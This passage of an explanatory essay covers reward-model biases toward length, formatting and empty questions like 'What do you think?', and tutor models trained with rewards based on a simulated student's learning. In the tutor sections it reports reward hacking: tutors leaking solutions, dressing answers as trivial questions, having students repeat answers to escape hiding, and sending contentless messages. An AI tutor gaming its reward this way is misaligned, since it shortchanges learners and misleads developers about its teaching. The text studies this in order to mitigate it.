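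CIRM altered only about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that it avoids a trade-off, because accuracy rose slightly both when the preferred answer was longer and when it was shorter. However, CIRM raised FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench only from 86.7% to 86.8%, while simply subtracting 0.001 points for each character in an answer raised it to 89.7%.

BiasReducer also raised accuracy on JudgeBiasBench from 67.0% to 73.9%. It raised accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8% on 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. This second test can't detect overcorrection, because a grader that always picked the shorter answer would get every pair right. The limit on lost accuracy should prevent the worst overcorrections, but it doesn't show that the edited model is neutral about length.

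None of the three methods covers questions or invitations to reflect. CIRM's five features are length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. Patterning targeted length and Markdown. BiasReducer covers length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It uses controlled rewrites for all of these except hedging, so its number for hedging reflects only how hedges occur in ordinary answers, where useful and useless hedges are mixed.

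Patterning would be the easiest method to aim at empty questions, because it can target any bias that a benchmark measures. A developer would need pairs in which only the worse answer ends with "What do you think?" and pairs in which only the better one does. The developer could then use susceptibilities to identify which training pairs had led the reward model to score answers higher for ending with the question. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced a side effect on safety prompts to a small class of training pairs this way, and confirmed the diagnosis by removing those pairs. The weights they calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for smaller and larger models in the same family.

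### Correcting one feature can strengthen another

A reward model corrected for length still responds to the other features it responded to before. Correcting one feature leads training to exploit another that is correlated with it, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. With the penalty, the model gave shorter answers, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift.

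This kind of training rewards high scores but also penalises straying from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of writing an answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(score / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. All the possible answers compete for probability, so lowering one answer's score makes every other answer more likely.

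Suppose a model is equally likely to give the shirt's price in a long explanation, in a bare sentence, or in a bare sentence followed by "What do you think?" The grader adds 1 point for the length of the explanation and 0.6 for the question, and β is 1. After training, 49% of answers are long explanations, 18% are bare and 33% end with the question. If the developer removes the bonus for length and trains again, 48% end with the question, even though the bonus for the question hasn't changed.

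A correction for length could therefore make empty closing questions more common. A penalty per token favours short additions. At 4 points per 100 tokens, the penalty would be about 0.2 points for "What do you think?" and about 1.5 for the whole of Reply B, which includes a useful hint. This is an inference, since the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues concerned confidence and the numbers in the example are invented. It also depends on the grader rewarding closing questions, and the evidence on that is mixed. If the grader penalises them, or if they mostly come at the end of long answers, the correction could make them rarer.

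Ordinary tests of a corrected reward model wouldn't reveal the shift, because they use a fixed collection of answers, while training changes which answers the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed collection alone can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. None of the 30 published works they examined on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to show success. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring how length, confidence and sycophancy change along with correctness.

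Liu and colleagues did much of this. They trained two small models, using both the original reward model RM-Mistral-7B and an edited version, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one, and the judge rated the shorter answers slightly better (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). The other model's answers were also shorter with the edited reward model, with no change in rated quality. Sycophancy fell in both models. These measures don't cover questions or confidence, which is the feature that rose in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. A developer worried about empty questions would also have to count the questions and have people check which ones left the reader something to do.

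### Why ignoring questions isn't enough

Adding questions to BiasReducer's list could also remove credit for support. In the earlier collection of 100 answers, 80% of those with a question gave support, compared with 20% of those without, so the direction in which h moves with questions is partly the direction of support. The grader added 0.6 for a question and 0.4 for support. If h represented only these two features, separately and on the same scale, the full edit would reduce the credit for a question to −0.02 and the credit for support to 0.03.

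The full edit makes scores uncorrelated with questions across the collection, even though answers with questions deserved higher scores on average because more of them gave support. The limit on lost accuracy would probably stop the edit before this point if supportive answers were labelled as better in the held-out data. Computing the direction from pairs of answers that differ only by added empty questions would be safer, because both answers in a pair would give the same support.

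Even a perfect edit would only remove the grader's bonus for questions like "What do you think?" To reward "What fraction of the old price is left after 20% off?" for being the right question, the grader would have to identify which step the question leaves to this pupil, and the edit would not add that ability if the grader lacked it before.

### Retesting a student on the same problem

A reward based on what a student can do needs no list of features. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor called TutorRL this way. The tutor, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, discussed a maths problem with a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B. The student then tried the same problem several times with the whole dialogue still in view. LLM judges also checked the dialogue for leaked answers and unhelpful teaching. The reward was

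reward = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise 0)

Here λ is the size of the penalty. Without it, the easiest way for the tutor to earn the reward is to tell the student the answer. If the tutor writes "The shirt cost £50" and the test asks what the shirt cost, the student can copy £50 and the tutor earns close to 1. If good hints would lead the student to the answer in 60% of attempts, the tutor would earn 0.6 on average by giving hints. The penalty therefore has to be above 0.4 to make telling the worse choice, and higher if the judges miss some leaks. On a harder problem, where hints lead to fewer correct attempts, even that penalty may be too small.

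The next table shows the effect of the penalty. The solve rate is the share of the student's attempts that are correct. The pedagogy score comes from a reward model from the MathTutorBench benchmark, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used only for evaluation. LearnLM is a commercial tutoring model.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with a leaked solution | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
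| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Trained on the judges' verdicts alone | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give students the answer. Tutors with little or no penalty also phrased answers as questions, such as "2+3=?", which left students only trivial arithmetic. Counting question marks would have scored these as teaching.

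The pedagogy score reflects leaks much better than the student's success. The tutor trained on the judges' verdicts alone scored 3.9, the same as the one trained with λ = 0.75, although its students improved by less than a third as much. LearnLM had the highest pedagogy score and the smallest improvement. The solve rate isn't a clean measure of learning either, because the student could still read everything the tutor wrote. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning properly would take a delayed test on new problems, and that nobody has validated their tutor with real students.

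### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that copying an answer would not help. Their training method, EDUARDO, tests the student on a variant of the tutored problem that needs the same method but has a different answer. In one pair, the student discusses the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 (53), then has to find the sum for 34,034 (50). Gemini 3.1 Pro made the variants by rewriting existing problems, then solved them without seeing the intended answers. Macina and colleagues kept a variant only if Gemini's answer matched the intended one and the variant was about as hard for the student as the original, which left 8,671 pairs.

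Before the test, they also replaced everything the tutor had written with "(hidden)", leaving only the student's own messages. The pupil with the shirt could use her message on the coat problem if she had written, "I have four fifths of the old price, so a fifth must be £10", but not if she had only written, "OK, £50".

The student, again Llama-3.1-8B, attempts each variant 16 times without any tutoring and 16 times after the dialogue. With p₀ and p₁ for the shares of correct attempts before and after, the gain is

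gain = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) if p₁ is higher than p₀, and p₁ − p₀ otherwise

For example, a student who goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10 moves from 0.25 to 0.625. The rise of 0.375 is half of the possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.5. A rise from 12 correct attempts to 14 also closes half of the remaining gap, so the gain is again 0.5. If the student drops from 4 to 2, the gain is −0.125. The reward shrinks when the tutor's messages or its hidden reasoning run too long.

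The dialogue must also meet the two yes/no criteria described earlier, on correctness and on handing over the solution. If it fails either, the tutor receives −0.2 regardless of what the student learned. The LLM judge gives three verdicts on each criterion, and the majority decides.

The handover gate treats questions more strictly than most of the rubrics in the previous section. A hint phrased as a question can still give the step away, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" breaks the rule if factoring is the key step. The judge must also quote the offending message. The gate could reject good questions too, because the tutor may not name the key method until the student has attempted something. A strict judge might reject "What fraction of the old price is left after 20% off?" as an opening question but allow it after a failed attempt.

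The correctness gate also fails a tutor that gets the student to repeat its words or that never engages with the problem. A tutor that only ever wrote "What do you think?" should fail for not engaging, if the judge applies the rule.

### What the tutor learned to do

Macina and colleagues hoped that the hidden-words test would stop the tutor from handing over solutions. To see which parts of the method mattered, they trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor, leaving out one part at a time. The table shows each version's simulated gain on the new problems, how often it handed over the solution, and how often MathTutorBench's scorer rated its message above a human teacher's at the same point in a recorded dialogue.

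| Version | Simulated gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The last version often ran out of space, which cut 40% of its dialogues short, so its 13% is probably too low.

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, yet the student's gain was practically the same. The student did about equally well whether it had worked out the solution or copied it. Hiding the tutor's words means that telling brings no extra reward, but it also brings no penalty, so training doesn't discourage it. Macina and colleagues conclude that a reward for learning gains can't by itself distinguish teaching from telling.

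The reward could be exploited in other ways. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that it appeared in the student's own messages, where it wasn't hidden. Others sent messages with no content and still earned a reward, because the student improved without help. A tutor that only asked "What do you think?" could be rewarded for the same reason. Macina and colleagues looked for such behaviour by reading dialogues and having another judge assess how much of the work the student had done.

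The unaided improvement also makes the gain harder to use as a measure of reasoning support, which compares a person's reasoning with and without the answer. The pre-test is the student's first attempt, made without preparation, so the gain combines the tutor's help with whatever the student gets from writing about the problem. Students still gained 0.13 to 0.14 with tutors that gave away the solution in 83–93% of dialogues. A control tutor that said only "Go on" for the same number of turns would show how much of a gain comes from the tutor.

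Training the largest EDUARDO tutor, which has 27 billion parameters, raised the simulated gain from 0.22 to 0.29. The tutor handed over solutions in 9% of dialogues both before and after training. Its teaching style changed more. On TutorMoments, a benchmark with a different simulated student, requests for justification rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%, and supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. In one dialogue about two number sequences, the trained tutor asked, "What's the key difference between Katie's sequence and Tom's?", and the student explained it. At the same point, the untrained model explained the difference itself and told the student which option to check.

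The handover gate allowed guiding questions, but the reward gave no credit for asking them or for asking the student to justify a step. This is some evidence that a reward for later performance can make good questions more common. The gates account for part of the change, since they penalise some alternatives, but the tutor turned mainly to questions even though hints, analogies and smaller sub-problems were also allowed. The instructions during training may also have helped, because they told the tutor that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words.

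The trained tutor never assigned independent work, although good teachers gradually withdraw their help. Its reward was based on a test after a single problem, but the benefits of independence appear over several.

### How far the simulated results can be trusted

The student in these experiments is a language model whose parameters never change. It learns only by having its earlier messages in context when it takes the test. A human pupil has to remember what she worked out, may get bored or discouraged, and can hold misconceptions that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't have. A tutor trained on one simulated student could also adapt to that student's particular mistakes. Macina and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and note that they compared versions using only one training run each, at one model size.

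The gates reintroduce an LLM judge, but it checks for specific things, such as a stated answer, which should be easier than rating how thought-provoking a question is. After training with the gates, the 4-billion-parameter tutor still gave away solutions in 31% of dialogues, according to a separate judge. Either the training judge missed many of these or the penalty was too small.

MathTutorBench's pedagogy scorer needs the most caution because it is itself a reward model and could have the bias at issue. It does penalize giving away solutions to some extent, since the tutor that leaked 89.5% of solutions got the lowest score in the TutorRL table. But Macina and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen3-14B, which gave away the solution in 98% of its full dialogues, beat the human teacher in 70% of comparisons. Both figures can be true because the comparisons used single messages from the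 middle of a dialogue, many of which may not have contained a solution. A good score for one message is therefore weak evidence of good tutoring over a conversation.

The trained tutors asked more questions and usually scored higher, possibly because their questions were useful or because the scorer rewards questions whether or not they are useful. A researcher could help separate these explanations by comparing scores before and after two edits: adding "What do you think?" to messages that give away the answer, and turning useful instructions, such as Reply B's, into questions. If both edits raised the scores, some of the tutors' apparent improvement would be due to the form of their messages. Neither study used the scorer in training, so the tutors didn't learn to exploit it directly.

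### Trials with people

Trials with human learners could settle whether judged quality predicts learning, but few are designed to do so. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial that combined a language-model tutor with a system for choosing the next exercise. Students whose exercises adapted to their progress did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who worked through a fixed sequence. The exam measured the right outcome, what students could do afterwards, but the trial tested the choice of exercises and not the tutor's wording. In the earlier trial of a scripted pair of tutors, the tutors engaged learners more than reading did but brought no significant short-term advantage in learning, so a judge that took engagement as a sign of learning would have been wrong.

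As Adak and colleagues describe them, neither trial compared a grader's scores for the tutor's messages with what the students learned. Even a study that measures both teaching quality and a later outcome answers the question only if it relates the two.

A trial could give pupils randomly chosen replies to the shirt problem, set them the coat problem a day later, and have several graders score the replies. Random assignment matters because a tutor may otherwise give its best-looking replies to the pupils who need least help. By the usual formulas, detecting a correlation of 0.2 between a grader's score and a pupil's later result takes about 190 pupils, and a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780. If some replies differed only in whether they ended with "What do you think?", the trial could also begin to show whether a grader's preference for the question matches any difference in learning.
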